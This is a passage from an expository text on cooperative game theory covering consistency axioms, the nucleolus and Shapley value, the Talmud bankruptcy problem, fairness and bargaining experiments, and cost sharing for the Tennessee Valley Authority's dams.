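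The argument for discarding the core is therefore strongest when participants are already committed, for example by a law that requires every town to join the project. No group can then leave, but a town can still neglect its own pipes or hide a cheap source of water. The core could still matter as a ban on subsidies between groups, but that is a fairness argument, and it has to be weighed against the unfairness of penalising someone for an improvement.

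The size of the violation also matters. In the Swedish project, the three groups that the Shapley value overcharges would save only 1.6% of their costs by leaving. Even modest legal or planning expenses could keep them in, so stability alone would be a weak reason to insist on a core division there. In the glove market, the left-glove owner and one right-glove owner could leave and raise their combined income by a fifth, so an agreement based on the Shapley value would be much more fragile.

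A planner who knows which group is likely to improve can sometimes keep both properties for that group alone. Hougaard and colleagues study rules that maximise social welfare over the core in games with at least four players. They prove that such a rule protects every member of a given coalition, with at least three players but not all of them, only if it always gives that coalition as much in total as the core allows, even before the coalition improves.

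### When new players arrive

Players can also discourage progress by refusing to admit newcomers. To deal with this, Yves Sprumont introduced the population monotonic allocation scheme in 1990. It specifies a division for every coalition that might form, and no player's payment falls when the coalition grows. Each coalition's worth stays fixed, and only the set of participants changes.

Such a scheme gives the grand coalition a core division. The members of any coalition S would receive v(S) in total if only S formed, and each gets at least as much in the grand coalition, so together they get at least v(S). The same reasoning applies to every smaller coalition, so each must also have a nonempty core. In convex games, applying the Shapley value to each coalition gives such a scheme. *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (2026) places the class of games with a scheme between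 the convex games and the games in which every coalition has a nonempty core.

The market with two buyers and two sellers shows that a nonempty core for every coalition is not sufficient for a scheme to exist. Suppose buyer 1 and seller 3 start alone and share 12. If buyer 2 arrives, competition between the buyers gives seller 3 the whole 12, so buyer 1 must have had 0 at the start. If seller 4 arrives instead, competition between the sellers gives buyer 1 the whole 12, so seller 3 must have had 0 at the start. They cannot both have started with 0, so however they split the 12, at least one of them will have a reason to oppose some newcomer, and no scheme exists.

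In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026), Blier-Wong and Lauzier apply Sprumont's condition to insurers, governments and other institutions that share risks. A coalition's worth is the amount by which pooling reduces its members' total cost of risk. Every coalition has a nonempty core if the members are risk averse, but this does not guarantee that existing members benefit whenever a new member joins. For example, admitting a country exposed to hurricanes may reduce a regional catastrophe pool's total cost of risk but leave the existing members with too much of the new exposure.

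If members share the savings in proportion to their stand-alone costs, the original members can lose when a new one joins, even if total savings rise. Suppose two insurers have costs of 50 each alone and 80 together, so each saves 10. A third insurer, with a stand-alone cost of 100, joins and raises the pool's cost to 176. Total savings rise from 20 to 24, but each original member now gets a quarter of them, or 6. The original members would still save at least 10 each only if the new pool cost 160 or less, which is 80% of total stand-alone costs, the same ratio as before.

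Blier-Wong and Lauzier look for conditions that rule out such losses. They examine a rule that shares savings in proportion to the risk each member brings, and another that uses the prices a competitive market for risk would produce among the members. The proportional rule never harms existing members if the pool's average risk, suitably scaled, becomes less variable with each new member. The market rule protects them under different conditions, and each rule sometimes protects them when the other does not. Applying the Shapley value or the nucleolus to each pool does not generally protect existing members.

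The pool's founders can write either rule into the founding contract, because calculating the payments requires information only about current members. A scheme designed for a fixed list of possible participants would lack this advantage, since founders rarely know who will apply later.

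## When some players are paid and leave: two kinds of consistency

Suppose the three towns agree on a division, and C takes its money and leaves. A and B could then apply the same rule to what remains. If the rule now gave A more than before, A would have a reason to reopen the agreement. A rule is consistent if it always gives the remaining players the same amounts as before, whichever players leave.

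To apply the rule again, A and B need a new game, which game theorists call a reduced game. Together they can share 120 minus C's payment. What each could claim alone is less obvious, because A and C could save 30 together but C has already settled. The nucleolus and the Shapley value are both consistent, but under different definitions of what a player could claim alone.

When there are only two players, both rules give each player what they could earn alone plus half of the surplus, a division known as the standard solution.

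### Hiring departed players at their agreed pay

Morton Davis and Michael Maschler introduced their reduced game in 1965. In this game, the departed players will still work with anyone who pays them the fixed amounts they settled for. A coalition of the remaining players can hire all, some or none of them, and it chooses whichever option earns it the most.

Let x be the original division and T the set of players who remain. Together they share v(N) − x(N∖T). The worth of a smaller coalition S is

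w(S) = max [v(S ∪ Q) − x(Q)]

where Q ranges over all sets of departed players, including the empty set.

At the nucleolus, (45, 45, 30), C leaves with 30, and A and B have 90 to share. A could hire C, but the two would save only 30 and C would take all of it. B would not hire C, because B and C save nothing together. A and B therefore both have an outside claim of zero and get 45 each, as before.

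The Shapley value, (55, 40, 25), fails this test. If C leaves with 25, A can hire C for 25 and save 30, which leaves A with 5. A and B have 95 to share, so A gets 5 plus half of the other 90, which makes 50, and B gets 45. The original division gave them 55 and 40.

### Recalculating pay in the smaller group

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, used a different reduced game. Here the departed players take part in every coalition that the remaining players form, but their pay depends on the coalition. Each gets what the rule would give them if nobody else were in the game. If L is the set of departed players and φᵢ(S ∪ L) is the rule's payment to player i when only S and L take part, the worth of S is

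w(S) = v(S ∪ L) − Σ φᵢ(S ∪ L)

where the sum runs over the players in L. Pérez-Castrillo and Sun (2021), in *Value-free reductions*, describe these payments as the departed players' fair shares of what the smaller group earns.

Under the Shapley value, C leaves with 25, and A and B have 95 to share. If A and C worked alone, they would save 30 and the rule would give them 15 each, so A has an outside claim of 15. B and C would save nothing, so B's claim is zero. A gets 15 first, and A and B split the remaining 80 equally, so A ends up with 55 and B with 40, as before.

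This time the nucleolus is not consistent. C leaves with 30, and A and B have 90 to share. Their claims are still 15 and zero, so A would get 52.5 and B 37.5 instead of 45 each.

Each rule passes its own test whichever town leaves:

| Town that leaves | Nucleolus: outside claims | Nucleolus: result | Shapley value: outside claims | Shapley value: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B 15, C 0 | B 45, C 30 | B 30, C 15 | B 40, C 25 |
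| B | A 15, C 0 | A 45, C 30 | A 30, C 0 | A 55, C 25 |
| C | A 0, B 0 | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 0 | A 55, B 40 |

### The same axioms lead to two rules

Suppose a rule assigns exactly one division to every game and satisfies three conditions:

- Covariance: if every worth doubles, every payment doubles. If a player brings a private income into the game, that player's payment rises by exactly that income and nobody else's changes.
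- Equal treatment: interchangeable players receive the same amount.
- Consistency: the remaining players get the same amounts when the rule is applied to the reduced game.

The only such rule is the prenucleolus with the Davis–Maschler reduced game and the Shapley value with the Hart–Mas-Colell reduced game. The prenucleolus equals the nucleolus whenever the core is nonempty.

Sobolev proved the theorem about the prenucleolus in 1975, using anonymity, the condition that players' names do not matter. *Reconfirming the Prenucleolus* (Orshan and Sudhölter, 2003) reports that Orshan replaced anonymity with equal treatment in 1993. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) states Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem with the same covariance and equal-treatment conditions.

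Neither theorem is stated in terms of complaints or marginal contributions. Someone can therefore have a reason to accept the nucleolus even if they doubt that the largest complaint deserves absolute priority, or to accept the Shapley value even if they doubt that additivity is a principle of fairness.

In the argument for the Shapley value, covariance lets us subtract what each player in a two-player game could earn alone. The players are then interchangeable, so they must split the rest equally. A and B would therefore get 30 each if only they took part, A and C would get 15 each, and B and C would get nothing.

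These amounts are also the outside claims in the Hart–Mas-Colell reduced games. When C leaves, A's claim is 15 and B's is zero, so A must receive 15 more than B. When A leaves, B's claim is 30 and C's is 15, so B must receive 15 more than C. The only division of 120 with these differences is (55, 40, 25). Once the rule is known for three players, the same reasoning determines it for four, and so on.

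It follows that any two players gain the same amount from each other's presence, a property called balanced contributions. A would get 15 without B, and B would get nothing without A, so each gains 40 from the other. A and C each gain 25 from the other, and B and C each gain 10. This is attractive for a partnership because neither member of a pair can complain that the other benefits more from working together.

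Hart and Mas-Colell also found a way to calculate the Shapley value from a number for each group, called its potential. The empty group has a potential of zero. Any other group's potential is the sum of its worth and the potentials of the groups formed by removing one member, divided by its number of members. In the three-town game, each town alone has a potential of zero, AB has 30, AC has 15 and BC has zero. All three together have (120 + 30 + 15 + 0)/3 = 55.

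Each town receives the amount by which it raises the potential of the whole group, which is 55 − 0 = 55 for A, 55 − 15 = 40 for B and 55 − 30 = 25 for C. Unlike the towns' contributions to the total savings, these amounts add up to 120. In *The Harsanyi Value*, Hart (1994) describes the existence of such a potential as essentially equivalent to consistency.

Sobolev's theorem is harder to prove because the outside claims depend on the division itself. A has a claim of 5 if C leaves with 25, but none if C leaves with 30. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of potential players, because the proof treats a game as what remains of a larger, more symmetric one after some players have left.

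### What Davis–Maschler consistency does not rule out

The core is also consistent in the Davis–Maschler sense. Suppose a coalition S of remaining players could claim more than its current pay x(S) by hiring some departed players Q at their pay x(Q). Then v(S ∪ Q) − x(Q) > x(S), so S and Q together could have earned more than their pay in the original game, and the original division would not have been in the core.

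Iñarra and colleagues compare the axioms and conclude that, when the core is nonempty, the nucleolus differs from it only in selecting a single division. This is a good argument for the nucleolus if one already accepts the core and wants one division from it, but it depends heavily on the requirement of a single division.

Suppose four players sit in a circle. Each can earn 1 alone, two neighbours can earn 7, and two opposite players can earn 4. Any three can earn 7, and all four can earn 12. (This is an example by Orshan and Sudhölter, with 3 added to each group's earnings for every player in it.) The nucleolus gives everyone 3, but (2, 4, 2, 4) also passes the Davis–Maschler test for every pair.

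For example, suppose players 3 and 4 leave with 2 and 4. Player 1 can hire player 4 and claim 3, while player 2 can hire player 3 and claim 5. Players 1 and 2 have only 6 to share, 2 less than the total of their claims, so each gives up 1 and they get 2 and 4 again. The division (4, 2, 4, 2) passes in the same way. Orshan and Sudhölter construct a solution that selects just these two divisions here. It satisfies all the axioms in every game, except that it does not always select a single division.

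Meinhardt (2026) notes in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* that this problem does not arise in three-player or convex games, where the prenucleolus is the only division that passes the test for every pair.

Hart–Mas-Colell consistency does not guarantee a core division either. In the glove market with one left glove, the left-glove owner leaves with their Shapley value of 2/3. The right-glove owners share the remaining 1/3 and get 1/6 each, although each has an outside claim of 1/2, the amount they would get as the left-glove owner's only partner.

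Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter (2021), in *Hart–Mas-Colell consistency and the core in convex games*, prove that a rule selects core divisions if it is consistent in this sense and always gives players at least their individual worth, in reduced games as well as in the original. The Shapley value meets the individual-worth condition in convex games, at least for the one- and two-player reduced games that the proof needs.

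### Which reduced game describes a real departure?

According to Pérez-Castrillo and Sun, Maschler argued in 1990 that when two rules satisfy the same basic axioms and differ only in their reduced games, the way to choose between them is to examine those games.

The Davis–Maschler version suits players who have agreed on fixed amounts. For example, C has a contract for 30 and will cooperate with anyone who honours it. The Hart–Mas-Colell version suits players who have agreed on a formula. If C is entitled to its share of whatever the project saves, it would get 15 from a plant it shared with A alone. Players seem more likely to agree on a formula in a lasting partnership whose membership may change, and on fixed amounts in a single construction project.

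Both versions can be unrealistic. Under Davis and Maschler's version, two players can base their claims on hiring the same departed player, who could not work for both at once. The agreed price may also make little sense for a smaller project. C's 30 is a quarter of what the three towns save, but it is all A and C could save together. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's, a coalition must include all the departed players, even if it would do better without some of them. The outside claims also depend on what the rule would pay in groups that never form, so someone who doubts the rule may doubt the claims.

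The Shapley value also satisfies a form of consistency that doesn't require recalculating C's pay. Driessen describes another reduced game, also by Sobolev, in which the departed player keeps their agreed pay. If the original game has n players, a coalition of s remaining players has an s/(n − 1) chance of including the departed player.

When C leaves with 25, A is equally likely to work with C and keep 5 or to work alone and earn nothing, so A's claim is 2.5. B would lose 25 by working with C and also earns nothing alone, so its claim is −12.5. A and B have 95 to share, and the standard solution again gives them 55 and 40. In this version B cannot turn C down, even though C costs 25 and adds nothing. Davis and Maschler's assumption that a coalition chooses whom to hire seems more realistic.

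Other reduced games lead to other rules. *Reduced game and converse consistency* compares three rules that satisfy the same basic axioms but use different reduced games: the nucleolus, the Shapley value and the equal allocation of nonseparable costs. In the three-town game, the last of these rules starts from what each town adds by joining the other two (120, 90 and 60) and subtracts 50 from each amount so that the payments add up to 120.

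The equal split appears if the departed players are no longer available to smaller coalitions at all:

| What a smaller coalition can do | Division of the savings | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hire any departed players at their agreed pay | 45, 45, 30 | Nucleolus |
| Work with all of them at recalculated pay | 55, 40, 25 | Shapley value |
| Work with all of them at their agreed pay | 70, 40, 10 | Equal allocation of nonseparable costs |
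| Work only with other remaining players | 40, 40, 40 | Equal split |

Pérez-Castrillo and Sun give the example of shareholders who leave a company. The last row may seem the most natural if they sell their shares and cut all ties, but under it A and B would share savings that depend on C's participation, even though neither could work with C without the other. This is odd unless C has agreed to work only with the full group.

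Consistency has little content until we say what the remaining players can do, even though it sounds like a requirement that everyone should accept. Once we have specified this, consistency has a practical use. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) notes that people who design bargaining procedures need ways to pay players out without changing what the others receive. Serrano's procedure for the nucleolus does this by having each creditor settle with the largest claimant and leave.

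### A bankruptcy problem from the Talmud

The best-known application of consistency is to a puzzle in the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors, and the estate is too small to pay them all. The Talmud gives a division for three sizes of estate. The table compares these with two other rules:

| Estate | Talmud | Shapley value | In proportion to claims |
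|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 16.7, 33.3, 50 |
| 200 | 50, 75, 75 | 33.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 100, 150 |

The Talmud's division is equal when the estate is 100 and proportional when it is 300, but neither when it is 200. According to Iñarra and colleagues, scholars found reasons for the equal and proportional divisions and attributed the division of 200 to a copying error. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes a literature on the problem that stretches over 1,500 years.

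In the 1980s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler turned the three cases into cooperative games of the kind in Serrano's procedure, where a coalition can count on whatever is left after the other creditors are paid in full. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* recounts their surprise when the nucleolus gave exactly the Talmud's numbers. Rabbi Nathan, who recommended these divisions, could not have known about the nucleolus, which Schmeidler published in 1969, so there had to be another explanation for the match.

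They found one in a different passage of the Talmud, about two people who claim the same garment. The first claims all of it and the second claims half. The second concedes the other half to the first, and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

The court in Serrano's procedure uses the same rule. If two people with claims d₁ and d₂ share an amount E, claimant 1 gets

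c₂ + (E − c₁ − c₂)/2

where c₁ = max(0, E − d₁) is what claimant 1 concedes and c₂ = max(0, E − d₂) is what claimant 2 concedes.

The division of the 200 estate follows this rule for every pair of creditors. The creditors owed 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller creditor claims only 100, so he concedes 25 to the larger one. They split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75 in total. The creditors owed 100 and 300 also share 125, with the same result. The creditors owed 200 and 300 share 150, which both claim in full, so they get 75 each. The divisions of the other two estates also follow the rule.

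Aumann and Maschler proved in 1985 that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division that agrees with the contested-garment rule for every pair of creditors. They also proved that this division is the nucleolus of the corresponding game. Iñarra and colleagues give a proof in two steps.

To show that there cannot be two such divisions, suppose there were. Some creditor i would get more in the first than in the second, and some creditor j would get less. Consider whichever division gives the pair more in total, or either one if the totals are equal. Under the contested-garment rule, neither claimant gets less when a pair has more to share, so both i and j should get at least as much in that division as in the other. But one of them gets less, which is a contradiction.

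We can use Davis–Maschler consistency to show that the nucleolus agrees with the rule. When everyone except i and j leaves, the amount i can claim without j equals the amount j concedes to i, and vice versa. For example, suppose three creditors are owed 100, 200 and 300, the estate is 200, and the creditor owed 300 takes 75 and leaves. The creditor owed 200 could form a coalition with the one who left, get 100, pay that creditor 75 and keep 25, which is also what the creditor owed 100 concedes. The standard solution then splits the rest equally, as the contested-garment rule does.

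The result also explains the pattern in the Talmud's numbers. The creditors share the estate equally until it reaches 150, when the creditor with the smallest claim has half of what they are owed. The other two share the next 100 equally, which gives the creditor owed 200 half of their claim. The creditor with the largest claim gets the next 50, so when the estate is 300, everyone has half of what they are owed. Above 300, the same steps apply in reverse to the creditors' losses. The political scientist Marek Kaminski showed how to build connected glass vessels that divide an amount of liquid equal to the estate in this way.

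### Does the Talmud support the nucleolus elsewhere?

Davis–Maschler consistency is easier to defend in bankruptcy than in most other settings. When one creditor is paid and leaves, the others keep the same claims and share what remains of the estate, so we don't have to imagine them hiring the departed creditor. Hart–Mas-Colell consistency is less natural here, because leaving a creditor out of the game means assuming they have received their full claim, regardless of what the division gives them.

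But consistency does not explain why two creditors should use the contested-garment rule. Modern bankruptcy law generally pays creditors of equal rank in proportion to their claims, and proportional division is consistent too. If the creditors owed 100 and 200 receive 33.3 and 66.7, dividing their combined 100 in proportion to their claims gives the same amounts. Someone who thinks two creditors should share proportionally will reach proportional division for three, not the nucleolus.

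In other games too, Yanovskaya finds in *Self-Covariant Solutions to Cooperative Games with Transferable Utilities*, Davis–Maschler consistency can extend two other two-player rules. One splits the total equally, and the other does so unless one player could earn more than half alone, in which case that player gets that amount. Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter report that extending this second rule with the Hart–Mas-Colell reduced game instead gives the Dutta–Ray solution in convex games. Consistency can extend a judgement about two people to a larger group, but a separate argument is needed to justify that judgement.

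The Talmud's examples are also limited evidence for the nucleolus over the Shapley value. Both rules agree with the contested-garment rule for two creditors, and they give the same division for estates of 100 and 300, differing only for the estate of 200.

In bankruptcy problems, the nucleolus never pays a creditor less when the estate grows, because the contested-garment rule never pays either member of a pair less when they have more to share. In other games, even convex ones, a player can receive less under the nucleolus when the total rises.

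Any rule that depends only on the worths has to treat the three towns like the creditors in the equivalent bankruptcy, with claims of 120, 90 and 60. But each town's "claim" is the amount it adds by joining the other two, and nobody owes it this money. If A and C have 75 to share, a creditor owed 60 can reasonably concede the other 15. It is much less clear why C should then receive half of the remaining 60, when A and C could save only 30 without B. For the towns, the argument from the Talmud depends on accepting that contributions should count as debts.

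## What people choose in experiments and in cost sharing

Someone who rejects the idea that contributions are debts may still think they should count for something. Researchers have tried to measure how much weight people give to contributions, some by asking people with nothing at stake to divide other people's money and others by letting players bargain over the money themselves. Planners have had to divide the costs of real dams and pipelines.

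### Judges with nothing at stake

For *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked 286 people, mostly students at or near Brown University, to act as judges. Each judge saw seven games with three recipients and divided the total in each. The judges earned a dollar per decision, whatever they chose.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the recipients earned virtual objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, by answering trivia questions. The 89 judges learned what each combination of recipients could earn with their objects, but not who had answered what. At the end of each session, one randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients received. In the second version, with 112 judges, the recipients got the same objects by chance. In the third, 85 judges divided the fees of three imaginary musicians who could perform as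 a duo or a trio but not alone. These fees were ten times as high as the amounts in the other versions, and nobody received them.

In one of the games the recipients were interchangeable, and 12 judges still divided the money unequally. De Clippel and Rozen dropped these judges, because they wanted to know what people who believe in treating equals equally do when contributions differ. The table shows the average choices of the others in the remaining six games, with the musicians' fees divided by ten:

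| Worth of 12, 13, 23; all three | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Judges, quiz | Judges, musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 0; 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.3, 24.4, 11.3 | 24.8, 25.6, 9.5 |
| 40, 40, 0; 40 | 26.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 40, 0, 0 | 17.7, 11.4, 10.9 | 21.7, 8.9, 9.4 |
| 40, 40, 20; 50 | 23.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 30, 10, 10 | 19.1, 15.2, 15.7 | 22.2, 14.1, 13.7 |
| 80, 60, 40; 90 | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 10 | 34.0, 29.0, 26.9 | 37.4, 29.6, 23.1 |
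| 30, 15, 15; 30 | 12.5, 12.5, 5 | 15, 15, 0 | 10.5, 11.1, 8.4 | 11.5, 11.6, 6.9 |
| 40, 40, 0; 70 | 36.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 40, 15, 15 | 27.7, 21.6, 20.7 | 33.1, 18.2, 18.7 |

The game in the second row is the glove market with one left glove. The judges gave the left-glove owner 44% of the money in the quiz version and 54% in the musicians version. The owner would get 33% under the equal split, 67% under the Shapley value and 100% in the core.

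The core predicts these choices badly. The average division lies outside it in every game except the last, where even the equal split is stable. To compare the other rules, we can ask what share of the money would have to change hands to turn the judges' average division into the one the rule recommends. Over the six games, the average share is:

| Rule | Quiz | Musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 8% | 14% |
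| Shapley value | 14% | 8% |
| Nucleolus | 27% | 21% |
| Best mixture of equal split and Shapley value | 1% | 2% |

In the best mixture, the Shapley value has a weight of 37% both in the quiz version and when the recipients got their objects by chance, and 61% for the musicians.

### The axioms that judges follow

De Clippel and Rozen had a theoretical reason to try such mixtures. They prove that, in three-player games where nobody can earn anything alone, a rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity must be a weighted combination of the equal split and the Shapley value. All the weight must go on the Shapley value only if the rule also satisfies the null-player axiom, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing.

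The averages satisfy symmetry, since interchangeable recipients got nearly the same amounts. They also come close to satisfying additivity. The game in the last row of the first table is the glove market plus a project that earns 30 if all three take part. Under additivity, someone who would split that 30 equally gives each recipient 10 more than in the glove market. In the quiz version, the averages rose by 10.01, 10.15 and 9.84.

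But the judges rejected the null-player axiom. In the game in the first row, the third recipient adds nothing to any coalition. Only 27% to 35% of the judges, depending on the version, gave this recipient nothing. On average, the judges gave this recipient $11.34 out of $60 in the quiz version and $13.00 when chance determined the objects.

One might expect the opposite, since the null-player axiom is easier to defend than additivity. A defender of the Shapley value can still argue that the judges were wrong to pay someone who contributes nothing, but cannot claim that everyone already accepts the null-player axiom.

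The support for additivity is weaker than the averages suggest. Few judges satisfied it exactly, and even the average awards violated it in one comparison in the musicians version. The game in the third row is the average of the glove market and the game with interchangeable recipients, so under additivity the first musician should have received $208 on average, but the judges gave $222. De Clippel and Rozen traced the difference to 21 judges who chose $300, $100 and $100, the only core division in that game. Additivity required these judges to give the first musician all $400 in the glove market, but only 5 of them did.

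In four of the six games, the Shapley value lies halfway between the equal split and the only core division. Judges who put a weight of 37% on the Shapley value in these games are therefore also putting about 18% on the core, and we can't tell from their choices which they had in mind. The other two games do separate the explanations. A mixture of the equal split and the nucleolus matches the quiz averages only if the weight on the nucleolus varies between 16% and 43% from game to game, while with the Shapley value the weight varies only between 32% and 43%.

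### Disagreement among the judges

The weight of 37% does not describe a typical judge. De Clippel and Rozen also matched each judge who had completed all seven games to the closest of several rules, allowing four possible weights on the Shapley value:

| Closest rule | Quiz | Chance | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 38% | 51% | 20% |
| One third Shapley value | 27% | 16% | 21% |
| Two thirds Shapley value | 24% | 15% | 26% |
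| Shapley value | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Nucleolus | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| A version of the Dutta–Ray solution | 3% | 2% | 4% |

In the chance version, half the judges were closest to the equal split, and the rest gave contributions anywhere from a little weight to full weight. The average of 37% combines these differing views.

Surprisingly, judges rewarded contributions as much when they came from luck as when recipients had earned them. One explanation is that people reward usefulness whatever its source. Another, which de Clippel and Rozen also consider, is that judges in the quiz version didn't know how hard the questions were and so treated the results as luck. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

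It also does not show why the musicians version led judges to reward contributions more. The story may have made the contributions easier to understand, or judges may have responded to the larger sums or to the money being imaginary. No recipient could earn anything alone in any of the games, so the results provide little evidence about how people would treat a player who could do well alone.

### Bargaining with one indispensable player

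A judge can pay the left-glove owner 44% without anyone's agreement, but bargainers need each other's consent and want the money for themselves.

J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth studied a game of the same kind as the glove market in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977). A monopolist bargained with two weaker players under six combinations of rules about what the players knew and whether they could communicate. The monopolist's payoff depended largely on these rules. The rules didn't change what any coalition was worth, so a theory based only on the worths cannot explain the differences in payoff. This supports the economists who doubt that the worths are enough to predict a division.

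A later paper, *Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game*, reports an experiment in which one monopolist faced six to eleven other players over seven rounds. The monopolist was especially powerful when the players could not communicate. In most conditions, the monopolist's payoff rose from round to round and approached the core. Communication probably helped the weaker players because they could encourage one another to hold out for more.

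Shapley thought that traders on the crowded side of a market could credibly threaten to act together. Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016), in *An experiment on a core controversy*, tested markets where, in the core, adding one trader to one side shifts the whole surplus to the other. Across several trading institutions, successful collusion was fairly rare and became rarer over time. The threat therefore seems hard to carry out in repeated trade, at least without a way to bind the participants.

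Lu and Stancsics (2024) let a monopolist and two identical smaller players bargain in a free format. The monopolist did better in games where two players could earn more without the third, but only when excluding one of the smaller players was a credible threat. The nucleolus predicts this direction, but the payoffs were much more equal than it predicts. Many groups split the money equally, and players often appealed to fairness.

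### Three-player games with a core

Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, gave 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo ten games in which three players, A, B and C, could earn 120 together and nothing alone. The amounts that pairs could earn varied, but AB could always earn the most and BC the least. For five minutes, any player could propose a team and a division of its earnings. The round ended once everyone in a proposed team accepted the proposal, and anyone left out got nothing.

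The students played 1,200 such rounds, and all three players reached an agreement in 367 of them. These agreements were more common when the core was nonempty, and became more common as it grew. In the game with the largest core, almost every group cooperated fully.

The 367 agreements divided the money as follows:

| Division | Agreements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same | 148 | 40% |
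| A and B get the same, C gets less | 115 | 31% |
| A gets more than B, and B more than C | 73 | 20% |
| Other | 31 | 8% |

The Shapley value gives A more than B and B more than C in all ten games. Only a fifth of the agreements had even this ranking.

Shinoda and Funaki explain many of the unstable agreements with an idea from the economist Reinhard Selten, who proposed in 1972 that players compare a proposal only with equal splits of what smaller teams could earn. In one of the games, AB is worth 90, AC 70 and BC 50. The division (50, 30, 40) is outside the core because A and B get only 80 together. But if they left and split their 90 equally, A would get 45 instead of 50, so A would have no reason to leave on those terms. Most of the agreements that fail even this weaker test fail because B and C overlooked what they could earn as a pair.

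Equality had less influence when B and C competed for A. In 265 rounds, A formed a team with C, although A and B could always have earned more together. In 242 of these, A got more than half of what A and B could have earned, so A did better with C than with an equal split with B. When Shinoda and Funaki let the students use a public chat window, full cooperation became more common, B and C got more on average, and A got less.

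Leng, in *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, provides a sharper test of where in the core people end up. The experiment involved 630 students at Nanjing Audit University, who played for 30 rounds. Three players could earn 150 together, and each could earn nothing alone. The table compares the average agreement among all three players in the second half of the experiment with three rules:

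| Worth of AB, AC, BC | Rounds in which all three agreed | Average division | Most equal core division | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 90, 80 | 48% | 67, 61, 22 | 70, 60, 20 | 70, 60, 20 | 60, 55, 35 |
| 130, 110, 60 | 31% | 85, 39, 26 | 90, 40, 20 | 90, 40, 20 | 70, 45, 35 |
| 130, 80, 60 | 85% | 70, 68, 12 | 65, 65, 20 | 80, 60, 10 | 65, 55, 30 |
| 130, 100, 40 | 56% | 86, 44, 20 | 80, 50, 20 | 100, 40, 10 | 75, 45, 30 |
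| 90, 50, 40 | 91% | 51, 51, 48 | 50, 50, 50 | 65, 55, 30 | 60, 55, 35 |
| 90, 70, 20 | 89% | 51, 50, 48 | 50, 50, 50 | 80, 40, 30 | 70, 45, 35 |

In the first two games, the core contains only one division, and the players came close to it. In the last two, the equal split is in the core and was the most common agreement. A and B could earn 90 without C but gained nothing from this, because an equal split already gave them 100.

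The most equal core division is closer to the averages than the nucleolus or the Shapley value is wherever the three rules differ. These players moved away from equality roughly as far as the core required. In these games, the most equal core division also has the highest product of payoffs, so Compte and Jehiel's model of selfish bargaining predicts the same division. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the players cared about equality or only about getting an agreement.

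The averages leave out the rounds in which some player got nothing. In the second game, all three players agreed in only 31% of the rounds. A and B left C out in 35%, and A and C left B out in 26%. A stable division existed, but the players often failed to reach it, and together they then earned between 20 and 90 less than they could have.

Whether the equal split is stable also matters in markets with more traders. He, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Matching with Transfers*, ran an experiment in which buyers and sellers formed pairs and shared the gains. Who traded and how much they gained in total depended on whether equal splits were in the core, although standard theory predicts that traders will find the best matching either way. When there were as many buyers as sellers, none of the existing rules for choosing from the core explained what individual traders earned.

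### What judges call fair and what bargainers get

Two of these games are similar enough to compare a judge's decision with a bargain. In de Clippel and Rozen's fourth game, the three pairs can earn 89%, 67% and 44% of the total. In Leng's second game, they can earn 87%, 73% and 40%. Each game has only one core division. The players' shares of the total were:

| | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
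| Core division in the judges' game | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Judges, quiz | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Judges, musicians | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| Core division in the bargaining game | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Bargainers, when all three agreed | 56% | 26% | 18% |

The judges gave the weakest player more than twice the core share, while the bargainers gave that player only a little more than the core share. In most bargaining rounds, one player got nothing. The two groups of students lived in different countries and had different instructions, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large.

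Bargaining data cannot show that people think the core is fair, because a bargainer who accepts 18% may consider it unfair and still prefer it to being left out. The judges' decisions are better evidence of what people think is fair, but the judges never had to keep a dissatisfied pair from leaving. If the recipients in the fourth game could have left, the two strongest would have rejected the judges' average in the quiz version, since it gave them $63 and they could earn $80 by leaving.

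Neither kind of experiment can show what is fair. Half the judges in the chance version preferred something close to equal division, but that is no reason for someone who believes people should be paid according to their contribution to change their mind. The experiments are more useful for checking factual claims, such as that players will reject a certain division or that everyone accepts a certain axiom.

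### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Planners had to share joint costs long before anyone ran these experiments. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation founded in 1933, built dams that served navigation, flood control and electric power at once. To decide what electricity users should pay for, it had to divide the cost of each dam among these purposes. In this application, each purpose is a player.

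As Driessen (1988), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Cost Allocation Problem*, explains, the problem involved two kinds of cost. Direct costs were traceable to a particular purpose, and the rest were joint. The reservoir method that American planners later used, called separable costs–remaining benefits, makes a similar distinction. For the three towns, it works as follows:

1. The plant for all three costs 480. Without A it would cost 400, without B 370 and without C 340. The separable costs, or the extra costs of including each town, are therefore 80 for A, 110 for B and 140 for C, which leaves 150 to divide.
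2. Each town would be willing to pay up to 200, the cost of its own plant. After paying their separable costs, A has a remaining benefit of 120, B of 90 and C of 60.
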